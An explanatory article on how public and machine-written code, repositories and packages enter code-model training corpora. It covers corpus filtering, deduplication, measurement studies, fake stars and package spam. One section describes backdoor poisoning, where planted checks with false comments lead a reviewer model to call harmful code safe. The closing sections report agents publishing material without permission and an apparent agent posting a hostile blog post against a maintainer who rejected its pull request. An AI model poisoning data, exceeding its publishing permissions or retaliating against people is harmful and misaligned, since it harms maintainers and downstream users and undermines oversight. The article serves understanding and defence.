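# Machine-written code, repositories and packages in the training data of code models

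## How public code becomes training data

A code model is a large language model that can write, complete, explain or repair computer programs. It learns from a code corpus, a large collection of source code and related text taken mostly from public websites where programmers keep their work. AI models now write a large part of the code on those websites, though the share is hard to measure. Some of it comes from assistants that finish a line for a programmer, and some from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little or no human typing. Developers who collect public code to train a new model therefore also collect the output of earlier models, along with anything malicious people have left there. How much of this material reaches the new model depends on which files the developers collect and which they discard.

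### Repositories, pull requests and packages

Programmers keep a project's files and the history of changes to them in a repository, usually on a hosting site such as GitHub. Each recorded change is called a commit. A repository may contain several parallel versions of the files, called branches. Visitors see the default branch first, and the maintainers treat it as the current version.

Someone outside a project who finds a mistake in it cannot edit the original repository. She can make a fork, which is a copy of the repository under her own account, correct the mistake there and open a pull request, which is a request for the maintainers to add the change to their version. They may merge it, ask for revisions, reject it or leave it unanswered for years. Bug reports and general discussion go into separate threads, which GitHub calls issues.

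Maintainers control what strangers can add to an established project, but anyone can open a free account and publish a new repository within minutes, without anyone's approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, describe the barriers to publishing or altering a public repository as minimal. Bots can hold accounts too, and many projects use them. *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots* (2020) adopts a definition under which a bot behaves on the site like a human user.

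A package is a finished piece of software that other programs can build on, and a package registry is the public index from which a tool fetches it by name. npm is the registry for JavaScript, and PyPI is the one for Python. One command downloads a package along with the other packages it depends on, and may run some of its code during installation. Here too, any account holder can publish, generally under any name not already taken. The registry holds its own copy of the code, which may differ from what the author shows on GitHub.

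### The Stack v2, step by step

Few developers have published a full account of how they assembled a code corpus. One of the most detailed comes from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of about 913 billion unique tokens (the word fragments and symbols a model reads) and the StarCoder2 models trained on it.

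The Stack v2 takes its source code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically copies public code, as the archive stood on 6 September 2023. It uses the most recent copy of each GitHub repository, and only the latest commit on the main branch. A bad file that a maintainer deleted before the archive's last visit is therefore absent, even if it remains in the project's history. A change in an open or rejected pull request is also absent from the project's files, because it never reached the main branch.

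The team then removed repositories with identical contents by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Identical contents give the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. Lozhkov and colleagues mention no separate rule for forks at this step, so an untouched fork counts as a duplicate of its original, but a fork whose owner has changed one line on the main branch counts as a new repository. If a contributor made her change on her fork's main branch, it may therefore enter the corpus with the fork even though her pull request was rejected, unless a later step removes it.

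The team then filtered the code by licence. A permissive licence lets others reuse code with few conditions, while a copyleft licence requires derived works to carry the same terms. The team had no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of repositories, so it ran a detection tool on individual files. It kept permissively licensed files and files with no licence, and excluded copyleft and commercial ones. The first version of The Stack had accepted only permissive licences. The change probably matters for machine-written code, because a project that someone generates with an agent and uploads without considering a licence can now be included.

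The team filtered for quality using features that a program can measure with little compute. It dropped files that had more than 100,000 lines, very long lines (with exceptions for some formats), large blocks of encoded data, or letters making up less than 25% of their characters. It also dropped files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines. That rule works for conventional tools that convert a specification into code and label the result, but a language model usually leaves no such label. Fifteen annotators reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130, and a virus scanner removed 59,442 of 654 million files. For ordinary source files, no step runs the code or compares it with its comments.

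### Finding near copies

Programmers copy a lot of code, so every corpus builder has to remove duplicates. Exact copies can be found by comparing a single hash per file. *MidTool* (2026), a recipe for training models to use software tools, normalises each text and then hashes it with SHA-256. Near copies need a more sophisticated method, and most builders use MinHash.

In The Stack's version, the program cuts each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and treats the file as the set of those runs. The similarity of files A and B is their Jaccard index:

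J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two files, J, is the number of runs of text that both contain, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of files would take far too long, so the program estimates J from a short signature of each file. It applies a random hash function to all the runs in a file and records only the smallest value. The chance that two files have the same smallest value equals J. Repeating this with, say, 256 hash functions gives each file a signature of 256 numbers, and the share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates J. A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, cuts the signatures into bands and puts two files in the same bucket if a whole band matches. The program then needs to compare only files that share a bucket.

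Lozhkov and colleagues set the threshold at J = 0.7 and kept one file from each group. They preferred files from repositories with more forks and more stars (bookmarks GitHub users add to projects they like).

A file of 200 tokens contains 196 runs, assumed here to be all different. Changing one token in the middle alters five of them, so the original and the copy share 191 of 201 runs, and J is about 0.95. Six scattered changes lower J to 0.73. A seventh lowers it to just under the 0.70 threshold, and the copy counts as a new file. The procedure therefore catches copying much better than rewriting. If a model solves the same exercise ten thousand times with different variable names and layouts, all ten thousand files may be kept.

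### What else goes into the mix

Lozhkov and colleagues added other material to the source files. The full mixture, for their largest model, looked like this:

| Material | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code from Software Heritage | 775.5 | 84.9% |
| Scientific papers, Wikipedia, web mathematics, Stack Overflow | 61.1 | 6.7% |
| Notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results) | 32.7 | 3.6% |
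| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Problem sets and compiler output | 11.8 | 1.3% |
| Issues | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Software documentation | 1.6 | 0.2% |

The training run passed over the data up to five times, so the model met whatever survived the filters, good or bad, repeatedly.

The team filtered pull requests much more strictly than source files. It began with about 300 million and dropped those that bots had opened, those on which only bots had commented, and those that nobody had approved or merged, which kept rejected proposals out of this part of the corpus. It also capped very busy repositories at roughly 100 pull requests each. About 3.3 million pull requests, around 1% of the original number, remained for training.

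The bot rule is easier to get around. For comments, the team recognised bots by account name, using the list in *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on the previous model. The list contains markers such as "[bot]" and "jenkins" and endings such as "-ci". Lozhkov and colleagues do not say how they recognised bots that opened pull requests, but they probably used the same list. Because the list matches only names, it cannot distinguish an agent working through its user's account from the user.

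Packages contributed almost nothing directly, because the team took only documentation from npm, PyPI and the other registries, starting with the most popular libraries. A package's code entered the training data only if it was also in a GitHub repository, either the author's own or one belonging to somebody who had copied the code. The team did not run the malware scan on the documentation.

### Newer corpora, and closed ones

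Model developers still use The Stack v2. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists it as a main source of raw code, alongside fresh extraction from GitHub. The dataset's 2023 snapshot contains some code written by early AI assistants but predates the wide use of agents.

The same is not true of its successor, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, whose full corpus holds code from 224 million repositories. Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly, finished on 7 August 2025, and derived a training set of about 4.9 trillion tokens, roughly six times the source code in version 2. It downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars, which closes most of the indirect route described above, and it left out issues and pull requests. When removing near-duplicates, it again kept one file per group, choosing first by stars. DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug had made the version 2 procedure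 discard more files than intended. The article also states that a 2025 crawl must contain substantial amounts of AI-written code, which is a reasonable inference, but it gives no count.

*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from similar raw material, about 192 million GitHub repositories, but kept about half of each near-duplicate group. Out of a hundred near-identical copies of a file, The Stack would keep one and UltraData-Code about fifty, so anyone who floods GitHub with variants of a file gets far more of them into the dataset. A language model also labelled 50,000 sample files per programming language, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. This gave about 400 billion tokens of code with clear algorithmic content, from which the team synthesised another 150 billion tokens of programming exercises. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model,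 the selection raised the score on EvalPlus, a benchmark of short programming tasks, by 7.80 percentage points. Replacing half the selected code with synthetic exercises added another 8.42 points.

Developers often produce machine-written training data deliberately. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2026) had an earlier Qwen model rewrite web pages into clean text, and the EvalPlus score rose from 54.38 to 63.09. The team aimed to use as little synthetic data as possible, because too much can narrow the range of a model's responses, and it dropped one style of rewriting that introduced invented references and web addresses. Unlike with machine-written code in a GitHub crawl, somebody chose the generator and looked at the output.

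Model builders differ on whether to train on pull requests. Hugging Face leaves them out, while the Qwen Team uses substantially more than before and turns them into exercises, each with a problem description, the surrounding code and the edit that solved the problem. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) starts from 16.4 million pull requests. Builders also reuse one another's data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) combines its own GitHub crawl with a code data set from the chip maker NVIDIA. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also takes its repositories from an NVIDIA corpus, keeping those in which at least 20% of the code files import another file from the same project. A file that one company's filters miss can therefore end up in the training data of several other companies' models.

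All of these developers chose to publish their training data. In 2024 Lozhkov and colleagues observed that OpenAI and Google disclosed no development details for GPT-4 and Gemini, and that even companies that released their models' weights, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, withheld the training data. Hugging Face wrote in 2026 that most code models still learn from unreleased data. Outsiders can trace each file in The Stack v2 to a specific revision of a specific repository. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) notes that this is impossible when a developer withholds the data, and that a published summary is no substitute because nobody can search it for a file. Most claims about what commercial models have learned from machine-written code are therefore inferences from open corpora.

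### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and public repositories play a different role in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus, so it learns to imitate every file left in it. Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which uses narrower material. The Qwen Team uses its code data, which runs to trillions of tokens, in this stage.

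Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, and developers select them more carefully. The Qwen Team used in-house data, questions grounded in documentation, and records of agents at work, which it verified by execution. At this stage, public code appears mostly as the code the agents were working on.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A coding agent needs an environment to work in. *SWE-World* (2026) describes the usual environment as the repository's files, a terminal, and a container, which is an isolated software installation with everything the project needs to run its tests. To build such environments from real work, the Qwen Team split each pull request into the faulty version, the correction and the tests, and had an agent construct a container in which the tests distinguish the faulty version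 from the corrected one. They produced about 800,000 more tasks by planting bugs in existing projects. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments from real issues and pull requests, and *DockSmith* (2026) reports more than 30,000 from over 15,000 repositories.

Here the model learns whatever passes the tests, rather than just learning to reproduce the repository's text, so a wrong test can do more harm than clumsy code. The Qwen Team had a similar problem when the agents that built environments took shortcuts, and they had to filter out checks that did not work.

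Packages are also installed at this stage. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), an agent inside a container reads a project's setup files, works out which packages the project needs and resolves conflicts between them. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that downloads during construction often timed out, so the developers prepared base images in advance and configured mirrors, alternative servers that hold copies of a registry's packages. A package that appears in no corpus can thus still run on a developer's training machines, and an agent that requests the wrong name may install the wrong package. This follows from the set-up, but none of these descriptions reports that it has happened.

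### Pollution and poisoning

Bad material can enter at any stage, by accident or on purpose. Pollution is bad or machine-written data that gets into a corpus without anyone intending to affect a model. Poisoning is data that someone puts in a corpus to change the behaviour of models trained on it. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present.

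Wang and colleagues show a small Java function that reverses a piece of text. The comment above it, however, describes a function that safely loads training data from disk. The function also contains a line that prints "Error" if 1 is smaller than 0, which is never true.

Suppose a student asks an agent for a library of small utilities. The agent writes a function with a pointless check and a comment copied from a neighbouring function, which is false in its new place. The student uploads the code without reading it. This pollutes the training data, and a model trained on it will probably learn slightly less well what comments are for. An attacker could write an identical file on purpose and put the same check and false comment into functions in many other repositories. A model that learns to summarise code from these examples can learn to produce the reassuring comment whenever the check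 appears. If the attacker later adds the check to harmful code, an automatic reviewer built on that model could describe the code as safe.

A corpus builder cannot tell from a single file whether an odd line was planted deliberately. The filters of The Stack v2 would probably keep the file either way, since its lines are short, it consists of ordinary letters and it matches no known virus. Near-duplicate removal would not help much either, because the functions around the line differ between files. Any sign of intent would come from comparing files and finding that the same odd line appears repeatedly next to the same wrong comment.

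Wang and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could get poisoned files collected. She can submit them to popular projects as pull requests, or publish her own repositories and buy stars and forks to make them visible. If a dataset builder keeps only the most-starred file in each group of near-duplicates, bought stars could also lead the builder to keep a doctored copy and discard a little-known original. Both methods take effort and neither guarantees that anyone will collect the repository, so Wang and colleagues expect the poisoned share of a real corpus to be very low.

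## How much public code AI systems write

Wang and colleagues expect poisoned files to be rare. Ordinary machine-written code is much more common but hard to count, because Git, the program that keeps a repository's history, stores an author's name and email address with every commit but has no field for whether a person or a model wrote the lines. Researchers therefore estimate the amount. Some search repositories for traces that coding agents leave, while others run a classifier, a program that labels code as machine-written or human-written based on its style. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same period.

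### The traces agents leave

Many agents read standing instructions from a file in the repository. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looks for a file named CLAUDE.md, and dozens of other agents read one named AGENTS.md. Developers usually commit these files so that every contributor's agent can use them. Agents also leave traces in the project's history. By default, Claude Code adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Some agents commit from their own accounts, and others open pull requests from branches whose names identify the agent, such as those beginning "copilot/".

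Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, listed such traces for 63 agents and searched 128,018 GitHub projects for them. They left out ambiguous traces such as CONVENTIONS.md, a file name that the makers of the agent Aider recommend but many projects use for rules meant for human contributors. They then checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, and fewer than 1% were plain mistakes.

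A trace shows that an agent took part, but not how much of the code it wrote. Suppose an agent and a person take turns on a pull request with ten commits, and the maintainer squashes the commits into one when merging. Robbes and colleagues count that commit as AI-assisted even if the person wrote most of it. Undercounting is probably the larger error. Users can turn off Claude Code's co-author line with one setting. Assistants that complete lines inside an editor leave no trace in the history, and a programmer who pastes in a function from ChatGPT leaves one only if she mentions it.

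### New projects

In February 2026 the team put the share of projects with agent use at 22.2%, or 28.7% on a less cautious estimate. All of those projects were at least six months old by then. For a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) ran the same search on 12,794 projects started after 29 August 2025. Each had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and none was a fork.

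Conservative estimates put agent use at 71.8% of the new projects and, in a fresh run, 26.5% of 127,670 older projects. Less conservative estimates are 76.2% and 32.9%, respectively.

Corpus builders want projects like these. They would pass common filters for popularity and size, and the rules of The Stack v2 would not exclude them for having an agent's instructions in the top folder. But they are too recent for the corpora described so far. Hugging Face finished its crawl for The Stack v3 three weeks before the oldest of them existed, so their code will first appear in the next corpora that developers collect.

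One instruction file or one co-authored commit is enough for a project to count as using an agent, so an agent may have written little of its code. To measure how heavily projects use agents, Robbes and colleagues calculated the AI-assisted share of each project's commits from the first trace of an agent onwards. They report that the share exceeds 20% in about 41% of the new projects, compared with 21% of the older ones.

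Those two percentages cannot refer to all the projects in the samples. In the same breakdown, 77% of the new projects have at least one AI-assisted commit, but the adoption counts elsewhere in the paper give only about 56%. The percentages apparently cover only projects with agent files. After adding the projects whose traces appear only in commits and dividing by the full samples, more than 20% of commits are AI-assisted in about 27% of new projects and 4% of older ones. These shares are lower than the paper's text suggests, but the contrast between new and older projects is sharper. A sizeable group of new projects also have more than 80% AI-assisted commits, which is very uncommon among the older ones.

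Robbes and colleagues think even this is an undercount, and their best evidence is the size of the commits they had classified as human. The median such commit adds 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones, not far below the 42 lines of the median AI-assisted commit. Many of these commits in the new projects probably came from agents that left no signature, since programmers are unlikely to have tripled the size of their commits within months.

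The sample may also over-represent projects written with agents. To qualify, a project had to reach 100 commits in at most about seven months, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects are tools for building or running AI agents, and their developers probably use them. Shell scripts, Rust and TypeScript are much more common in the new projects than in the older ones, and Java and C++ are much less common, so the machine-written share of a future corpus will probably vary considerably by language.

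### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched far more widely. They used World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other hosting sites. Most of these repositories would never reach ten stars. They looked for four kinds of trace: bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags that some tools add to the developer's own name, and configuration files.

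The number of commits found depends heavily on which trace is searched for. In the archive's October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's own bot account found 28,154 commits. Including commits with its signature in the message raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. In a hand-checked sample, every bot-account match was correct, but only 75% of the message matches across all agents were, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller. Neither search finds commits from which the developer removed the signature. A corpus builder who looked only for bot account names, as Lozhkov and colleagues did with pull-request comments, would miss about 29 of every 30 Claude Code commits that the two searches found.

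Pull requests give a different picture again. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, an existing data set of 932,791 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
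| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The gap is too large to be explained by the difference between the two periods. Codex usually works on OpenAI's servers and submits its work as a pull request. When a maintainer squashes the pull request, the agent's name disappears from the project's history. Claude Code usually works on the developer's own machine and commits directly. Codex therefore appears dominant in counts of pull requests but barely shows up in counts of commits.

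In the census, AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% of all commits not made by conventional bots between December 2025 and March 2026. These figures cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, so the share across all public repositories must be lower. The per-agent list for those months omits GitHub Copilot's agent, which was the most active in the previous snapshot, and it is unclear whether the 6.7% includes that agent's commits.

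The census figure is much lower than the levels in the new projects, but the two do not conflict, because the census includes large, long-running projects in which hundreds of people commit and one of them once tried an agent. Such a project has great weight when commits are counted, but only as much as a three-month-old application with one author when projects are counted.

### What classifiers find

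*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of a study published in *Science* in 2026, examines the code itself rather than traces. The team trained a classifier on human-written and machine-written functions. The human examples were mostly Python functions from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the machine examples, the team had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The functions in each pair do roughly the same thing and differ mainly in who or what wrote them. The classifier separated the two kinds well on examples it had not seen, and the team then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub.

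In December 2024, by their estimate, AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that contributors in the United States added or substantially changed. The estimates for other countries were lower:

| Country | AI-written share of new Python functions, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The American figure covers all the US-based users the team could identify, while the others come from samples of 2,000 programmers per country. The Chinese figure may also be inaccurate because many programmers there use a different hosting site, Gitee. Among Americans, people new to GitHub relied on AI for 41% of their functions, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

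Robbes and colleagues, by contrast, searched for traces of coding agents and found so little agent use in 2024 in an early run that they dropped the year. Both findings can be right, because most programmers in 2024 got machine-written code from editor completions or chat windows, which a trace search cannot detect. A project's history from that year may therefore look entirely human-written even if a model wrote a third of its recent functions.

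A classifier's reliability depends on how often it mislabels human code, and one way to test this is to run it on code written before AI coding tools existed. Daniotti and colleagues report an AI-written share of about 0% for 2020, followed by jumps after the releases of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which is what one would expect if the classifier works.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, found a very different pattern. They applied the detector DetectCodeGPT to eight well-known repositories, using one snapshot from each October from 2021 to 2025. The detector inserts random spaces and line breaks into code and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to it. A large drop counts as a sign of machine writing. They write in their summary that the share flagged as machine-written fell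 in a majority of the repositories, but in their detailed results it fell clearly in four, rose clearly in one and changed little in three. It fell from 82% to 70% in go-github, a Google library, and rose from 11% to 22% in Act, a community project.

No model can have written 82% of go-github by October 2021, a few months after the first preview of GitHub Copilot. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the early figures as a baseline rather than a measure of real use. Much of the flagged code was in tests, which people also write in a repetitive way, and repetitive code can cause false positives. The results also depend heavily on the detector's threshold. When the team lowered it by 20%, the detector flagged over 90% of the code in every repository.

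With a baseline that high, a fall of ten or fifteen points is weak evidence that programmers used AI less. It could equally mean that the projects acquired less repetitive code, or that newer models write code the detector no longer recognises. The study also differs from the others in measuring all the code in each repository, much of it years old, whereas Daniotti and colleagues looked only at functions somebody had just written or changed. Their Python study therefore deserves far more weight in estimating how much new public code AI writes, although its data end before agents became common.

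### From projects to lines

The figure of 71.8% is easy to misread as the share of code that AI wrote in new projects. With some assumptions, it is possible to work out what the results of Robbes and colleagues imply for lines of code. Their breakdowns, scaled to all 12,794 new projects, give this distribution:

| AI-assisted share of a project's commits | Share of new projects |
|---|---|
| None found | 45% |
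| Under 1% | 5% |
| 1% to 5% | 11% |
| 5% to 20% | 12% |
| Over 20% | 27% |

If every project made the same number of commits, AI-assisted commits would make up between about 6.1% and about 30% of the total. The lower estimate is for every project at the bottom of its range (27% × 20% + 12% × 5% + 11% × 1%), and the upper is for every project at the top (27% × 100% + 12% × 20% + 11% × 5% + 5% × 1%).

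Now assume that commits have their median sizes, 42 added lines with AI and 29 without, a ratio of 1.45. If c is the AI-assisted share of commits, the AI-assisted share of new lines is

1.45c / (1.45c + 1 − c)

This gives about 9% at the low end and 38% at the high end.

The calculation so far assumes that a model wrote every line in the AI-assisted commits and people wrote every line in the others. If people wrote half the lines in the AI-assisted commits, the range drops to between 4% and 19%. If a model wrote every line in the AI-assisted commits and half the lines in the others, the range rises to between 54% and 69%. An adoption rate of 71.8% is therefore compatible with a machine-written share from 4% to 69%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the commits with no trace of AI use.

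Median commit sizes are also a poor guide to totals. Robbes and colleagues examined 790 Claude Code commits from their earlier sample and found that the median commit added 70 lines, while the mean was 3,743 because a few commits were very large, including one that added 1.6 million lines.

The share of machine-written code would be lower in a whole corpus than in the new projects, because a corpus also contains old code. The older projects in the comparison outnumber the new ones by ten to one. If projects in both groups had the same average size, new projects would supply 9% of the combined code, and their machine-written lines would be only about 6% of the total even at the top of the range. Agents and assistants have also added an unknown amount of code to the older projects. The share will rise with each crawl, but more slowly than the figures for new projects suggest.

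### How good the code is

Machine-written code need not harm a corpus if it is as good as the human code around it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, but did not measure how common AI code is. They searched GitHub for source files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", removed irrelevant matches and worked out which function or file each comment described. For each piece of AI code, they looked for human code of similar length in the same language and repository, written before the project's first known use of AI.

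The team ran CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known patterns of mistakes. It raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. Much of that difference came from alerts about unused or ineffective code, which were the largest category in both groups and more common in the human code. High-risk alerts were almost equally common overall, at 0.514 per thousand lines of AI code and 0.52 per thousand lines of human code, but AI code had more of them in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

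Mao and colleagues also found that about 14% of lines in the AI code had a copy elsewhere, compared with 28% in the human code, mostly because people reuse code across files. If whole AI-written files are also duplicated less often, near-duplicate removal will discard a larger share of human code than of machine code, slightly raising the machine-written share of what remains.

This comparison has a selection problem. A programmer who credits ChatGPT in a comment is probably more careful than one who does not, and she has already discarded the suggestions that failed. Most of the sample comes from chat assistants rather than agents, which may be why Mao and colleagues found AI-involved commits smaller than human ones, while Robbes and colleagues found them larger. The human code was also deliberately chosen to be older, so some of the difference may reflect changes in programming habits.

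There is less evidence on agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted (undid with a later commit) 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, an open-source agent, the rates were 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for humans. A low revert rate may mean that the code is sound or that nobody looked closely. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. In that study, work sped up for about two months, while complexity and warnings from code-checking tools increased over time. This is compatible with the CodeQL result, since a project can collect more warnings just by growing faster.

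Ji and colleagues ran their detector on files with known security flaws and classified 10.79% of the flaws from one public database as probably machine-written. Since the same detector flagged most of a 2021 library, this figure is weak evidence on whether AI causes security flaws.

Mao and colleagues saw little difference between AI-involved and human code in the first week after a commit. Over 90 days, the AI-involved code needed more follow-up changes, concentrated in a minority of commits, and took longer to settle. This delay may be the most useful finding for corpus builders, because a crawler that copies a repository soon after one of those commits will collect the code before it is corrected.

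## Bulk repositories, spam pull requests and unauthorised publishing by agents

The projects counted so far mostly belong to people who wanted a working program, but hosting sites and registries also receive a lot of material that nobody asked for. Scammers and speculators publish thousands of repositories and packages, and strangers send maintainers pull requests that an agent wrote in minutes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents they were running had put material on public sites without permission. These sources vary widely in how much they produce and how likely it is to end up in a code corpus.

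### Throwaway repositories and bought stars

Some repositories are made to steal from people who run their code. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes one that posed as a blockchain application and stole its users' cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. Merchants sell stars openly, usually in lots of 50 or 100. Besides scammers, their customers include start-ups that want to impress investors and some programmers who want to improve their job prospects.

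To estimate the scale, He and colleagues built StarScout, a program that searches a public log of GitHub activity for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that act together on ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of them starring each one within 30 days. Real users sometimes fit these patterns by chance, and fake accounts star famous projects as camouflage. The team therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if it gained more than 50 suspect stars in at least one month, making up over half of that month's total, and if suspect stars exceeded 10% of all the stars it ever received.

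Researchers found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns between July 2019 and December 2024. The trade surged in 2024, and in July of that year repositories with campaigns made up 16.66% of those that gained at least 50 stars. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of the stars given in a month, because famous projects collect so many real ones. Buying stars therefore hardly changes the ranking of well-known projects, but it matters a lot among new and obscure ones.

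Nobody can prove from public data that a particular star is fake. The best evidence for the method is that 90.42% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Most of the missing repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were bait for malware. They also read a sample of the remaining repositories and classed 22.6% as spam or phishing. The others were mainly AI projects, blockchain projects, ordinary applications and tutorials.

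None of this requires a language model, since a short script can copy one repository under a hundred names. He and colleagues do not estimate how much of the code AI wrote.

Most of the malicious repositories probably vanish before a corpus builder sees them. The number online on a given day is roughly

N = r × d

where r is the number of new repositories per day and d is the average number of days each one stays up. If scammers publish 100 a day and GitHub removes each after ten days, a crawler will find about 1,000 of them, although the scammers publish 36,500 in a year. Ten days is a reasonable guess, since 83.9% of the repositories with campaigns had less than ten days between their first and last recorded activity, though some may have stayed online longer than that. He and colleagues also note that World of Code, the archive behind the census of 180 million repositories, holds only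 a small portion of the deleted ones. When a crawler does reach a batch of clones, near-duplicate removal leaves few of them.

Fake stars may affect a corpus more than the malware does, because both versions of The Stack favour starred repositories when choosing among near copies. Five stars are enough to get a fork into version 3, and merchants usually sell stars in lots of 50 or more. Version 2 counted forks as well as stars, but merchants appear to sell forks too, since about 7.5% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns split their activity almost entirely between starring and forking.

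A builder could instead check whether other software uses a project. He et al. found 738 packages linked to repositories with fake-star campaigns. Half of the packages had at least 380 stars, yet about 70% had no dependent packages in their registry. Dependents are a better sign of real use than stars, but people have faked dependents too.

### Packages published to earn tokens

The blockchain project tea.xyz rewards open-source developers with a cryptocurrency token. In April 2024 the security company Sonatype reported about 15,000 npm packages that people had published only to collect these rewards. *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reports that researchers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, switched on a new detection rule on 24 October 2025 and had identified more than 150,000 such packages by 12 November.

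The packages contained little code or copied code and had no real function. They listed one another as dependencies, often in circles, which made them look widely used and raised the payments. According to Arghire (2025), in *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*, each also carried a program that published more packages in an endless loop. Earlier reports had traced roughly 80,000 of them to 18 accounts. In an article published the day before, Arghire (2025) reported that an Indonesian operator was probably responsible, based on comments in the code and the style of the names. The automation seems to have been conventional, since AWS mentions AI only as part of its own detection system.

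AWS calls the packages malicious, although they contained no overtly malicious code. They wasted the registry's storage and made useful packages harder to find. Their text would be worthless to a corpus builder, but very little of it would end up in the corpus. The Stack v2 took no package code from registries, and near-duplicate removal would discard most of the copies. The Open Source Security Foundation also gave every reported package a public identifier, on average within 30 minutes, so a builder can exclude them all by name. Even if somebody had uploaded each package to GitHub as a separate repository, 150,000 of them would add less than 0.1% to the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3.

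### Pull requests from strangers

Publishing junk in a registry takes up little of other people's time, but opening a pull request means asking a particular maintainer to read it. GitHub writes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that opening a pull request has never been easier, while reviewing one still takes a person about as long as it ever did. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests across the site in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. In *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, basilsworkshop relays a post in which GitHub's chief technology officer attributes the load to agents, whose use accelerated sharply from mid-December 2025. The monthly figures count only merged pull requests, so they leave out those that maintainers rejected.

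In one widely known case from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that the change was clearly AI-generated and responded to an issue labelled as good for beginners. The account that submitted it apparently ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating autonomous agents, and it replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, the account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", the persona of an AI agent, and Shambaugh had referred to the agent's own website when explaining his decision.

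It is unclear how much of this a person directed. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls the account an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as AI systems on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The news site Ars Technica withdrew its report on the dispute because it contained quotations that an AI had made up. The rejected change led to a discussion thread, a hostile blog post that an agent apparently wrote, and a news article with false quotations, all on public pages that web crawlers could copy.

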